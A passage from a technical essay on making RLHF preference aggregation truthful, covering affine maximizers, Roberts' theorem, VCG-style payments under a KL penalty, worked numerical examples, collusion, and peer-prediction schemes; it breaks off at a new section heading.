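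Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, found the same structure while working on differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the distribution of results. The *exponential mechanism* they studied sets probabilities the way the best policy under the RLHF objective does, with a prior distribution in place of the starting policy. They proved that these probabilities maximize expected total value minus a KL penalty, and that suitable payments make the mechanism truthful.

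Their proof rests on a short calculation. Let R(y) be the weighted sum of the rewards for response y, and let π\* be the policy proportional to π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/τ). For any policy π, the training objective equals

a constant − τ × KL(π ‖ π\*),

where the constant does not depend on π. The divergence is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π\* is the unique best policy.

When all outcomes have equal prior probability, the penalty amounts to a reward for *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The survey *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) describes the mechanism in this case as maximizing total value with one extra player who cares only about entropy. The payments are the usual ones for this enlarged group. In RLHF, the extra player would want the policy to stay close to the starting policy, and would never misreport because the developer sets the penalty.

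The calculation also gives the payments. Suppose the weights are equal to 1, and let π₋ᵢ be the policy that the developer would train without annotator i. Moving from π₋ᵢ to π\* lowers the others' objective by τ × KL(π\* ‖ π₋ᵢ), so under the Clarke pivot rule this is what annotator i pays. In other words, annotators pay in proportion to how far their reports move the policy. What remains for an honest annotator is

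U(r) = τ × log(the sum over responses y of π₋ᵢ(y) × exp(r(y)/τ)).

This is a smooth convex function of the annotator's rewards, and its gradient is the trained policy, as truthfulness requires.

In the earlier example with brief, detailed and useless answers, each of the two groups could gain by hiding how much it liked its second choice. With these payments, group 1 pays 0.077 if both groups are honest, which leaves it with an average reward of 0.655 after the payment. If only group 1 lies, it pays 0.235 and is left with 0.600, so the higher payment more than cancels what it gains by lying.

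The argument does not depend on the KL divergence. Sun and colleagues prove the same result for a family of penalties that measure the distance between the trained and starting policies. *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* instead attaches bonuses to individual actions in particular situations. In a chatbot, bonuses for individual responses would only shift the total rewards, so always giving the top-scoring response would still be optimal. The KL penalty favours mixtures of responses because it increases steeply as a policy abandons responses that the starting policy would give.

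The penalty must be independent of the reports. If a developer chooses τ after seeing how much the annotators disagree, the reports affect the bonuses, and the payments above no longer guarantee truthfulness. The same problem can arise if the annotators' earlier answers helped train the starting policy, because an annotator who expects this may have a reason to lie in the earlier round.

The rule must also find the best policy exactly. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, consider this intractable for a full language model. They warn that the standard payments can fail to ensure honesty if training stops at a worse policy. Their mechanism instead samples a limited number of candidate replies and calculates the probability of each from the reported rewards. For any fixed set of candidates, these probabilities satisfy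 cyclic monotonicity, so truthful payments exist even if there are too few candidates to approximate the best policy over all replies.

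## Checking the dimension condition: how rich annotators' preferences are

Roberts' theorem also requires that annotators can assign any values to the outcomes. With four outcomes, each annotator's four values must be able to vary independently. Preferences over text may not meet this condition, even though they have many dimensions, such as accuracy, tone, length and caution. A handful of features can distinguish thousands of responses, but the theorem needs about as many independent values as there are outcomes. To isolate this condition, I assume that the developer can charge annotators and picks one of finitely many outcomes without using chance.

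In *Multi-Unit Auctions*, Dobzinski and Nisan (2010) place most interesting problems between two extremes. At one extreme, a single number describes each person's preferences, and economists understand the truthful rules well. At the other, valuations have no structure, and Roberts' theorem applies.

### One number per annotator

Suppose a chatbot's answers can be short, medium or long, and each annotator values every step up in length at the same amount, θ. An annotator with θ = 3 values the three lengths at 0, 3 and 6. One number therefore determines an annotator's values for all three outcomes.

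A rule is *monotone* here if raising one annotator's reported θ, with the other reports fixed, never makes the answers shorter. Threshold payments make every monotone rule truthful. For each step up in length, the developer charges the annotator the lowest θ they could report and still get that step. Each step is worth the annotator's true θ to them, so they want exactly the steps that cost less than that, and an honest report produces those steps.

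For example, suppose that θ is never negative and that the developer adds the square roots of two annotators' reports. Answers are medium if the sum exceeds 1 and long if it exceeds 3. If annotator 1 reports 9 and annotator 2 reports 1, the sum is 4 and the answers are long. Given annotator 2's report, any positive report from annotator 1 makes the answers at least medium, and a report above 4 makes them long. Annotator 1 therefore pays 0 + 4 = 4 for two steps worth 18 in total. If annotator 1's true θ were 2, reporting it would lead to medium answers, and lying to get long ones would mean paying 4 more for a step worth 2.

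This rule is not an affine maximizer, because its boundary between medium and long answers is not a straight line. Reports of (9, 0), (0, 9) and (2.25, 2.25) all lie on that boundary, since their square roots add up to 3, but no straight line passes through all three. With unrestricted valuations, adding square roots failed with three outcomes because it could produce cycles. Here an annotator's lead for long over medium always equals their lead for medium over short, so one total decides both comparisons and no cycle can arise. Carbajal and colleagues give the economist Roger Myerson's revenue-maximizing auction as a prominent example of a truthful rule of this kind.

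### Counting the dimensions of a linear reward

Roberts' theorem requires that an annotator's values for the m candidate responses can be any m numbers. If rewards are linear in d features, each annotator has only d free weights. Adding the same amount to every value doesn't affect incentives, so it is enough if the differences in value between one fixed response and the other m − 1 can be any numbers. But d weights can produce at most d independent differences, so valuations are restricted whenever there are more than d + 1 responses.

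*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) points out that responses far outnumber features in practice, and that with d features and more than d + 1 responses, most possible rankings can't come from any linear reward. In its smallest example, three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in ascending or descending order, two of the six possible rankings, so no annotator with such a reward can like the middle response best.

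Adding features enriches annotators' preferences less than one might expect. With two features and ten responses, an annotator's weights point in some direction on a plane. As this direction turns through a full circle, each of the 45 pairs of responses changes order at most twice, so at most 90 of the 3,628,800 rankings can occur.

Annotators' values for complete policies can have too few free numbers to meet the dimension condition, even if rewards are not linear. Suppose the developer picks one of three responses for each of ten prompts. There are 59,049 such policies, but if each annotator values a policy by adding up their values for its responses, 30 numbers determine that annotator's value for every policy.

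### Length and formality

If the dimension condition fails, Roberts' theorem does not apply, but that doesn't prove that other truthful rules exist. An example with two features shows that they can. Suppose responses are short or long, and formal or informal, and each annotator's value for a response is the sum of their values for its length and its formality. One truthful rule lets annotator 1 choose the length and annotator 2 choose the formality.

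Suppose annotator 1 values a long answer 2 units more than a short one, and a formal answer 10 units more than an informal one. Annotator 2 values a short answer 3 units more than a long one, and an informal answer 1 unit more than a formal one.

| | Short, formal | Short, informal | Long, formal | Long, informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Annotator 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
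| Sum | 13 | 4 | 12 | 3 |

The answers will be long and informal, the combination with the lowest total. Yet the rule is truthful without payments. Annotator 1 can change only the length, and values long answers 2 more than short ones, whether or not they are formal. Annotator 2 can change only the formality, and prefers informal answers at either length. This is a simple case of voting by feature, which developers can also use as a training method without payments.

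No affine maximizer reproduces this rule, whatever its weights and bonuses. If annotator 1 had a positive weight, they could overturn any lead that the bonuses and annotator 2's values gave informal answers by valuing formality highly enough. With equal weights and a bonus of 100 for informal answers, for example, any value above 101 would be enough. Since the rule gives annotator 1 no say over formality, annotator 1's weight must be zero. Annotator 2's weight must also be zero, because annotator 2 has no say over length. But an affine maximizer needs at least one positive weight.

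Mishra, Nath and Roy (2017), in *Separability and decomposition in mechanism design with transfers*, study additive valuations more generally. They allow payments and assume at least three options for each feature, such as short, medium and long answers. They call a rule *unanimous* if it picks any outcome that everyone likes best. They prove that every truthful, unanimous rule picks the option with the largest weighted sum of values for each feature separately. The weights can differ between features, so the developer could count annotator 1 twice for length and annotator 2 twice for formality. The developer can also calculate the payments one feature at a time. With only two options per feature, as in the table, even more rules are truthful, including a separate majority vote on each feature.

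Without unanimity, the choices for different features no longer have to be separate. In one example, the developer gives one combination a bonus of 1, another a bonus of 0.95 and all others nothing. When all values are close to zero, the combination with the bonus of 1 wins. If one person's value for an option of the second feature rises to 0.1, the combination with the bonus of 0.95 wins, and the choice for the first feature changes too.

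Mishra and colleagues state that their rules never pick an outcome when everyone prefers another, but the table shows that this is wrong if the weights differ between features. Both annotators in the table would prefer short, formal answers, which are worth 10 and 3 to them, to the chosen answers, which are worth 2 and 1. Each annotator gets their preferred option on the feature they care less about, so both would gain by trading. Adding a third, unpopular option for each feature would not fix this.

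Such preferences are always possible if one annotator has relatively more weight on one feature and another annotator has relatively more weight on a different feature. So with three or more options per feature, a developer who wants a truthful rule without such losses must use the same relative weights for every feature. This makes the rule weighted-utilitarian, even though Roberts' theorem does not apply.

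### When combinations matter

Additive values always satisfy one equation:

v(short, formal) + v(long, informal) = v(short, informal) + v(long, formal).

For annotator 1 in the table, both sides of the equation equal 12. Because of the equation, only three of the four outcomes' values can vary freely. If annotators can value every combination separately, all four can, and the rule fails.

Suppose annotator 1 wants long answers only if they are formal, and annotator 2 wants formal answers only if they are short. If the answers are short and formal, annotator 1 would rather have long ones. Once they are long, annotator 2 would rather have informal ones. Annotator 1 then wants short answers, and annotator 2 wants formal ones again, so each annotator's best vote depends on the other's.

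The developer could try to fix this by asking annotator 2 which formality they want at each length, and then giving annotator 1 the length that is better for them in view of those answers. But annotator 2 can then gain by lying:

| | Short, formal | Short, informal | Long, formal | Long, informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Annotator 2 prefers formal answers at both lengths. If annotator 2 reports this honestly, the answers are long and formal, which is worth 3 to annotator 1 and 1 to annotator 2. If annotator 2 instead claims to prefer long answers to be informal, the long option is worth nothing to annotator 1, so the answers become short and formal, and annotator 2 gets 5.

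The proof of Roberts' theorem shows why a cleverer version would not work either. In the earlier table with additive values, long informal answers win although both annotators prefer short formal ones, annotator 1 by 8 and annotator 2 by 2. If both annotators reverse all their preferences, short formal answers win although both now prefer long informal ones by the same amounts.

With unrestricted values, no truthful rule can give both of these results. Suppose both annotators are indifferent between the two winning outcomes and find the other two nearly worthless. Long and informal must then win, because it has gained value relative to every other outcome since the original table. But short and formal must also win, because the same is true of it relative to the reversed table, and only one outcome can win. With additive values this contradiction can't arise, because the equation prevents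 these two outcomes from both being worth far more than the other two.

### Between one number and complete freedom

Having as many free numbers as outcomes is not always enough for Roberts' theorem to hold. In the example with outcomes X, Y and Z, each annotator's three values could vary independently between 0 and 1, and a truthful rule still failed to be an affine maximizer. Mishra and Sen note that such a failure requires at least two annotators. With only one, the theorem holds for any bounded range, because the prices the annotator faces act as negative bonuses.

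That many free numbers are not always necessary, either. Carbajal and colleagues' version of the theorem for five or more outcomes covers annotators who are each indifferent between at least two outcomes, and the tied outcomes can differ between annotators. Such an annotator has fewer free numbers than outcomes but can still value any two or three outcomes above all the rest. With additive values, by contrast, every annotator's values satisfy the same equation.

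The theorem also fails if each annotator finds every outcome either acceptable or unacceptable and values all acceptable outcomes equally. Carbajal and colleagues cite work by Debasis Mishra and Souvik Roy on such preferences. One simple truthful rule picks the outcome that the most annotators accept and breaks ties in a fixed order. An annotator can never gain by accepting a bad outcome or rejecting a good one. The rule ignores how much each annotator would pay, so no weighted sum reproduces it. Annotators often label responses as acceptable or not, but the labels alone don't prove that an annotator values all acceptable responses equally.

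Lin and Tran (2017), in *Two-player incentive compatible outcome functions are affine maximizers*, observe that there are very few sets of possible valuations on which every truthful rule is an affine maximizer. They study finite lists of valuations, which could arise in training if each annotator had to choose one of a few preset profiles. With two people, three outcomes and three possible valuations each, they find a truthful rule that no weights and bonuses reproduce. Changing two numbers in the second person's list makes that rule an affine maximizer. They prove that with two people, any truthful rule can be made an affine maximizer by changing one person's list, although the change may also affect which other rules are truthful.

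A developer can often check whether payments could make a rule truthful without knowing whether it is an affine maximizer. A rule is *weakly monotone* if, whenever a change in any one annotator's values switches the outcome from a to b, that annotator's value for b minus their value for a has not fallen. Every truthful rule satisfies this condition, which is the two-report case of cyclic monotonicity. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant-Strategy Implementation*, proved that for deterministic rules the condition is also sufficient in several settings, including auctions of several objects. In a supplement, they show by example that this result requires finitely many outcomes.

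Carbajal and colleagues cite a later result that covers every *convex* set of valuations, meaning one that contains every mixture of any two of its members. Linear rewards with arbitrary weights form such a set, because averaging two annotators' weights gives weights that another annotator could have. So with finitely many responses, a developer who uses linear rewards only has to compare reports two at a time.

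The attempted fix in which annotator 1 gets the better length fails this test. At annotator 2's original values of 5, 4, 1 and 0, the answers are long and formal. If annotator 2's values for long, formal and long, informal answers rise to 3 and 4, annotator 2 prefers long answers to be informal, and the outcome switches to short and formal. But annotator 2's lead for short, formal answers over long, formal ones has fallen from 4 to 2, so no payments can make this rule truthful.

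Weak monotonicity is better for checking a rule than for finding one. Dobzinski and Nisan object that it applies to one person at a time and is not specific enough to be a useful description of truthful rules. They find such a description for some *multi-unit auctions*, in which a seller offers identical items and bidders care only about how many they get. Two items and two bidders give six possible allocations, including those that leave items unsold, but each bidder's valuation has only two free numbers.

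Their *triage auctions* are truthful but are not affine maximizers. Suppose Alice values one item at 10, Bob values one at 2, and neither wants a second. The best allocation gives them one each, for a total value of 12. In one version of the auction, Bob's price for both items is Alice's 10 divided by 0.8, or 12.5, and his price for one is 10 less, or 2.5. He won't pay 2.5 for an item he values at 2, so it remains unsold. Alice gets the other for 0.5, and the total value is 10.

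No fixed bonus could produce this result, because the item would remain unsold even if all the values were a million times larger. A weight of zero for Bob would not explain it either, because this version treats the two bidders alike. This version always achieves at least 80% of the best possible total, and other versions come as close to 100% as the seller likes.

The choice of truthful rules is still quite narrow. For two items and two bidders, Dobzinski and Nisan prove that triage auctions are the only truthful rules that always achieve more than half of the best total, if the allocation must not depend on the currency. They also cite earlier results showing that affine maximizers are the only truthful rules when two bidders must always receive all the items between them. *A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms* (2009) proves the same for a variant called extended multi-unit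 auctions, as long as at least three outcomes are attainable.

### A test for a reward representation

In a pipeline with linear rewards, the developer can check whether the reward representation lets annotators value every combination independently. The developer lists the feature values of each candidate outcome, subtracts those of one fixed outcome from all the others, and counts how many of the resulting lists are linearly independent. With m outcomes, valuations are unrestricted if this number is m − 1 and annotators can have any weights. If the number is smaller, the values satisfy at least one equation, and Roberts' theorem does not apply as it stands.

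In the length-and-formality example, one feature is 1 if an answer is long and 0 otherwise, and the other is 1 if it is formal and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the features of a short, informal answer from those of the other three types leaves (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The third list is the sum of the other two, so only two are independent, and the theorem needs three. Adding a feature that is 1 only if an answer is both long and formal changes the lists to (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which are independent, so the theorem applies again.

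Learned features can therefore change whether the dimension condition holds. A reward model with 4,000 features can usually give three candidate responses any three rewards, so the condition will normally hold for a choice among them. If the features are fixed, it cannot hold for a choice among 10,000 responses, but it might if the developer retrains the whole network for each annotator, because the features can then change too. Nasipuri and colleagues mention richer features as one way to make more rankings possible. However, each independent feature can remove an equation that allowed other truthful rules, which is a drawback for a developer who wants truthful reports.

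If annotators add up their values across prompts, richer features don't remove the equations between the values of complete policies. The theorem may then apply to each prompt separately but not to the policy as a whole. If the model can change its response to one prompt without affecting the others, the result of Mishra and colleagues allows different weights for different prompts. For example, a cardiology clinic could count for more on questions about the heart, and a children's hospital on questions about children. With suitable payments, this rule would be truthful, but it would not be an affine maximizer over complete policies.

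The test must also cover annotators' actual preferences, which may be richer than the reward model allows. A form that asks separately about length and formality can't record that an annotator wants long answers only if they are formal. Such an annotator may have no vote that is best however the others vote. If annotators with unrestricted valuations always had such a vote, the developer could ask for their valuations and cast it for them. This procedure would be a truthful rule for unrestricted valuations, so with three or more attainable outcomes it would have to be an affine maximizer.

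## Building a truthful pipeline with payments

If a developer can charge annotators and trains on a weighted sum of their rewards, there are charges that make honesty everyone's best report. This holds whether or not Roberts' theorem applies, because an affine maximizer with the right payments is truthful for any set of possible valuations. Sun and colleagues work out the charges for groups that share the cost of one language model. The procedure has five steps:

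1. Fix the weights, the starting policy and the strength of the KL penalty before any reports arrive.
2. Learn each annotator's reward function from that annotator's answers alone, on a money scale.
3. Train the policy on the weighted sum of these rewards minus the KL penalty.
4. For each annotator in turn, train another policy without that annotator's reward.
5. Score the policies from steps 3 and 4 on everything in the objective except that annotator's reward, and charge the annotator the difference. If the annotator's weight is not 1, divide the charge by it.

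In Sun and colleagues' version, a group's weight is the number of people in it, and its valuation is already the sum of its members' valuations, so the last division is unnecessary.

### Two groups and two responses

Suppose a chatbot can give one of two responses to a prompt, the starting policy gives each half the time, and the KL penalty has strength τ = 1. Group 1 values the responses at 2 and 0, and group 2 values them at 0 and 1. With equal weights, the total rewards are 2 and 1, so the trained policy gives response 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731.

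To find group 1's charge, the developer trains a policy for group 2 alone. It gives response 1 with probability 0.269, which is worth 0.731 to group 2, and the KL penalty is 0.111, leaving 0.620. The joint policy is worth only 0.269 to group 2 and has the same penalty, leaving 0.158. Group 1 therefore pays 0.620 − 0.158 = 0.462. The table shows what happens if group 1 reports other values:

| Group 1 reports | Probability of response 1 | True value to group 1 | Charge | Net |
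|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.120 | 0.880 |
| (2, 0), the truth | 0.731 | 1.462 | 0.462 | 1.000 |
| (3, 0) | 0.881 | 1.762 | 0.829 | 0.933 |
| (4, 0) | 0.953 | 1.905 | 1.075 | 0.830 |

Without charges, group 1 would gain from every further exaggeration. With them, it does best by telling the truth.

The charge for reporting (4, 0) combines group 2's 0.684 loss in reward with a 0.391 rise in the KL penalty, both measured against the policy trained for group 2 alone. If the developer charged only for group 2's loss, group 1 would net 1.221 by lying, more than the 1.000 it gets by being honest. Sun and colleagues note that the KL penalty prevents them from using the standard payments unchanged.

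They also cap each person's reward at 1 and let groups report their own sizes. Group 1 would then be two people who each value response 1 at 1, and reporting (4, 0) would mean claiming four members. The same charges therefore stop groups from overstating their size.

### How much the developer can change the charges

A developer who wants to adjust these charges, for example to raise more money, has little room to do so if the training rule is continuous, meaning that similar total rewards lead to similar policies. Sun and colleagues prove that any other truthful charges can then differ from these only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report. Training with a KL penalty meets the continuity condition.

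The usual proof moves gradually from one report to another, which seems impossible when group sizes are whole numbers. Sun and colleagues solve this by using an intermediate report that values all responses equally. A group that makes this report has no effect on the policy, whatever size it claims, so the proof can change the group's claimed size at that point.

Two further requirements nearly determine the remaining amount. If the developer never wants to pay a group, it cannot give discounts, because a group that values all responses equally already pays nothing. If no honest group may end up with a negative net value, the developer cannot always add a fee. For example, if the starting policy almost never gives a group's favourite response and every other group opposes that response, the trained model is worth almost nothing to the group. Any sizeable fee would then make its net value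 negative.

### Training again without each group

Ten hospitals would need eleven training runs, one for the final model and ten to calculate the charges. Sun and colleagues propose two shortcuts.

One alternative to retraining without a group is to use the intermediate models that developers usually save during the main run. The developer picks whichever saved model is best for the rest of the objective. This needs no extra training, and the charge is never negative because the final model is among the candidates. But a group's report affects which models the run passes through, so truthfulness is no longer certain. Sun and colleagues expect this influence to be hard to exploit in practice.

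With two responses, a group can easily gain by lying when payments are computed from saved models. In an example with the same starting policy and penalty, group 2 values response 1 at 1 and group 1 values response 2 at 0.5. If both are honest, training raises the probability of response 1 from 0.5 to 0.622. If the probability rises steadily, no saved model is better for group 2 than the final one, so group 1 pays nothing and gets 0.189. If group 1 claims to value response 2 at 1, the probability stays at 0.5, and group 1 again pays nothing but gets 0.250. If payments were computed by full retraining instead, group 1 would net 0.161 by being honest and 0.130 by lying.

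The second shortcut is to retrain without each group but stop early. A group's report cannot affect the run that excludes it, so honesty remains the best choice. But the final model may suit the others better than the early-stopped one, and then the developer has to pay the group. Suppose both groups value response 1 at 1. Each pays 0.067 with full retraining, but receives 0.053 if the developer stops before the policy has moved at all.

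Soumalias and colleagues avoid retraining with a mechanism called MOSAIC, which samples candidate replies when a user asks a question and only needs to query existing models. In their example, a user asks how to learn a musical instrument online, and a company that gives lessons and another that sells instruments both want the reply to mention them.

As the number of candidates grows, the result approaches that of the fully trained policy. A general model rarely mentions particular brands, so the developer gives it short factual descriptions of the advertisers to get useful candidates sooner. Under MOSAIC, an advertiser can lose on a single reply. Group 1 could likewise lose if it paid 0.462 for one conversation, since the chatbot would give the worthless response 27% of the time. These losses average out over many conversations.

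In *LLM-Auction*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) derive truthful payments for a similar advertising system but consider them too computationally demanding. They instead use a simpler charge, which is each advertiser's own bid times its ad's performance, such as its click rate.

In the example with rewards (2, 0) and (0, 1), group 1 would pay its reported value for response 1 times the probability of that response, so an honest report would leave it with no net gain. If group 2 is honest, group 1 does best by reporting 0.43 instead of 2. Response 1 then appears only 36% of the time, and group 1 nets 0.567. Zhao and colleagues show that advertisers who maximize value minus payment will underbid in this way, but advertisers who want as much exposure as possible at a fixed target return have no reason to underbid.

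### Experiments with Llama 2

Sun and colleagues also added their charges to the Llama 2 7B experiments in which a group gained by overstating its size or by subtracting part of the other group's reward from its own. They tried group sizes of 3 and 7, 5 and 5, and 7 and 3. In every case, the charge rose enough that the group got the highest net value by reporting honestly.

A further test had three groups that cared about helpfulness, harmlessness and humour and had 4, 5 and 3 members. The first group misstated its size:

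| Claimed size | Value to the group | Charge | Net | Developer's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.51 |
| 4, the truth | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

If the group claims six members, nothing changes, because the developer chooses from a limited set of blended models and the same one wins. If it claims eight, it gets a much better model but pays far more than the improvement is worth to it.

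The theory guarantees that honesty is the best strategy when the developer picks the best model from a fixed set. The experiments therefore mainly show how large the gains and charges are with real reward models. They don't test whether people would understand the charges or respond to them.

Sun and colleagues also simulated 100,000 cases with five groups and ten outcomes. One group overstated the value of its favourite outcome and understated that of its least favourite by the same amount. After the charge, the group lost an average of 0.0056 when this amount was 0.1 and about 0.00001 when it was 0.001.

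Similarly, group 1 in the two-response example loses only 0.001 by reporting (2.1, 0) instead of (2, 0). The charges barely discourage small lies, though they strongly discourage large ones. But small lies also do little damage, because a group's loss from lying equals the fall in the developer's objective.

### Calculating charges from comparisons

Sun and colleagues assume that groups submit complete reward models. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, calculate the same kind of payments from pairwise comparisons. When everyone has equal weight, such payments are known as Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments. The paper's main example is an electricity grid that pays households to shift their heating, but the method also fits annotators with linear rewards.

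The planner asks each person K questions, chosen to reveal as much as possible about that person's feature weights, and fits a separate Bradley–Terry model for each person. The planner then treats the fitted values as reports and uses them to compute the outcome and payments. With high probability, a person can gain at most on the order of d/√K by lying, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. Asking four times as many questions halves this bound, which does not depend on the number of possible outcomes.

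Only errors in a person's own fitted values can give that person a reason to lie, because errors in other people's values enter the objective and the payment in the same way. A hospital with plenty of data therefore has little to gain by lying, even if the developer knows little about the other hospitals.

The number of features, d, is a more serious obstacle. The guarantee requires more than d(d + 1)/2 questions per person, which is 55 for ten features but over eight million for a reward model with 4,000. The guarantee is also weaker for people with very strong preferences, because they answer almost every question the same way and so reveal little about how strong those preferences are.

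Landolt and colleagues simulated households that answered 1,000 questions as if their costs were higher or lower than they really were. The largest gain from lying was 0.22 when the planner paid each household its estimated cost, and 0.03 with VCG payments. In a repeated version, the planner alternates between asking questions for a flat payment and using what it has learned. The average gain from lying per round approaches zero if people's preferences stay the same.

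The method also assumes that the planner knows how noisy each person's answers are, which is necessary to convert fitted rewards into money. In an appendix, Landolt and colleagues suggest learning this from choices between two payments for the same outcome. That seems unlikely to work, since someone who struggles to choose between two chatbots will still take $5 over $4 every time. The planner would conclude that this person's answers are very consistent and would underestimate how much money their preferences are worth. Varying the outcome and the payment together would be better, and their model also allows this.

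Noise also depends on effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an annotator's commitment as the factor that multiplies reward differences in the Bradley–Terry formula, so less committed annotators give noisier answers. In that case, a noise level measured in one task may not hold in the next. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistencies that lean in one direction, which is a deeper problem because asking more questions of the same kind would not remove the bias.

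Sun and colleagues show that if the reward the developer uses for each response is always within ε of the reward a group reports, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by lying. This holds whether or not the remaining error is biased. For 100 people with rewards between 0 and 1 and errors of up to 0.05, the limit is 10, out of a possible total of 100.

Some of these gains would also help the developer. With the charges in place, a group's net value equals the developer's objective minus an amount the group cannot affect. If the other groups' rewards are accurate, a lie can therefore benefit the group only by improving the objective. For instance, the lie might offset a known error in how the developer measures the group's preferences.

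### Who sets the weights

With these charges, honesty is each annotator's best strategy for any positive weights, so truthfulness doesn't determine how much each annotator should count. In the two-response example, doubling group 2's weight makes both responses equally likely. Group 1's net value falls from 1.000 to 0.566, and group 2's rises from 0.186 to 0.283.

Which weights are reasonable depends on why the developer wants annotators' feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes between annotators who extend the developer's own preferences to new cases, those who provide evidence, and those who have authority over the result. Annotators in the first role should count for more if they reproduce the developer's judgments well, and those in the second if they are reliable. In both of these roles, an annotator's own stake in the result is a source of error, and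 the developer would rather remove it than put a price on it.

Charging annotators for influence fits the third role best, because it is the only role in which the developer wants to maximize what the annotators themselves value. In that role, the weights determine how much power each person has, so they need a political justification, such as equal weight for everyone affected. A developer who weights annotators by reliability should measure reliability on separate data, since annotators could otherwise raise their own weight through their answers.

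Many developers never choose weights. In the pooled training that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, each annotator's weight is their share of the labels, so whoever labels the most has the most influence.

### Surplus, collusion and consent

The charges are not designed to cover the cost of training. In the two-response example, group 1 pays 0.462 and group 2 pays 0.083, whatever the training runs cost. Landolt and colleagues list this lack of budget balance among the known weaknesses of VCG payments.

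Refunding the surplus can restore the incentive to lie. Suppose the developer splits the surplus of 0.545 equally between the two groups. Group 1 then ends up with 1.27 if it reports honestly. If it reports (4, 0) instead, the surplus rises to 1.092, and group 1 ends up with 1.38 after receiving its half. The developer can avoid this by giving the money to someone with no say in the model, or by making each group's refund depend only on the other groups' reports.

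The charges also fail to prevent collusion. Suppose group 1 consists of two clinics that report separately and each value response 1 at 1. If everyone is honest, each clinic pays 0.111 and nets 0.620. If both clinics claim a value of 5, the model gives response 1 almost every time. Each clinic then nets 0.982 and pays only 0.017, because the model would have been nearly the same with just the other clinic's inflated report. Group 2's average reward drops from 0.269 to almost zero.

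Such an agreement is fragile, because each clinic would do slightly better by staying honest while the other exaggerates, and a clinic that exaggerates alone nets only 0.340. But a single organization with two accounts doesn't have to trust anyone, because it controls both reports. By exaggerating under both names, group 1 could cut its total charge from 0.462 to 0.035 and nearly double its net value. The developer therefore needs to know who is behind each account.

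An honest group that would use the model anyway never loses by taking part, even if it has to pay. It could instead report that it values all responses equally, pay nothing and have the model trained without its input. Reporting honestly is at least as good for the group as doing this. In the example, an honest report is worth 1.000 to group 1, and the alternative is worth 0.538.

Charging people who expect a wage is harder. The developer could pay them a fixed amount and deduct the charge. If group 2's report is fixed, group 1's charge stays below 1.32 however much the group exaggerates, so a wage of 1.32 would always exceed the charge. A fixed wage doesn't affect incentives, but the developer would probably lose money overall. Some people will give up money for influence, as the players did to teach an AI fairness. But hospitals that already share the cost of a model are much more likely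 to accept such charges than crowdworkers are.

### Why paying for agreement is not enough

When developers pay annotators, they more often want to reward careful work. One way is to mix in test questions with known answers and pay for correct responses. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies how to assess and motivate annotators. These methods encourage effort, but an annotator with a stake in the model can correctly answer any test questions they recognize and lie on the rest.

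*Peer prediction* schemes, which include output agreement, pay annotators according to how their reports relate to others' reports. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes the original mechanism, by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. The mechanism requires each person's information to help predict what others will report. It makes honesty the best choice if everyone else is honest, which is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness.

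Paying people to agree with each other is not generally enough to make their reports truthful. According to *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), people can gain by shifting their reports towards what they initially expected others to say.

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) designs a payment rule for comparisons. Suppose an annotator picks response A over B. The developer finds a second annotator who compared B with another response, C, and a third who compared A with C. The first annotator gains 1 if the second picked C and another 1 if the third picked A, and loses 1 for each who did not. If A is better than B, then B is likely to lose to other responses and A is likely to beat them. Random answers earn nothing on average. In tests on sushi and music preference data, honesty paid better than misreporting even though the data did not fully satisfy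 the paper's assumptions.

Two of these assumptions fail when annotators have a stake in the outcome. First, Chen and colleagues assume that people care only about their expected payment, but an annotator with enough at stake in the outcome will give up the bonus to influence it.

Second, the model treats everyone's answers as noisy observations of the same underlying ranking, so people who really disagree can lose money by being honest. Suppose 80% of annotators rank A first, C second and B last, and the rest have the opposite ranking. An annotator in the minority who honestly picks B over A loses 1.2 on average, but would gain 1.2 by picking A. The payment would push the minority to hide the disagreement that the developer needs to aggregate.

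A larger pool of annotators can help when people have different expectations about each other's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, proves that honesty is approximately the best strategy in this case if the pool is large and representative. With many peers, an annotator gains little by tailoring a lie to particular people. But a larger pool does not address the incentive to lie that comes from having a stake in the outcome.

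Peer prediction is also vulnerable to coordination. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) points out that, besides truthful reporting, peer prediction always has equilibria in which reports carry no information, such as everyone giving the same answer. People reported honestly in some experiments but colluded on uninformative answers in another.

In theory, a large enough reward can overcome a private stake. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes such a scheme for AI agents that hold different beliefs about one another. The designer scores each agent's reports about the others to learn that agent's preferences, then sets a reward that cancels its private gain from disobeying. This works because rewards for AI agents can be unlimited and cost the designer nothing. To do the same with people, a developer would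 have to match each annotator's stake with real money.

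## Building a truthful pipeline without payments

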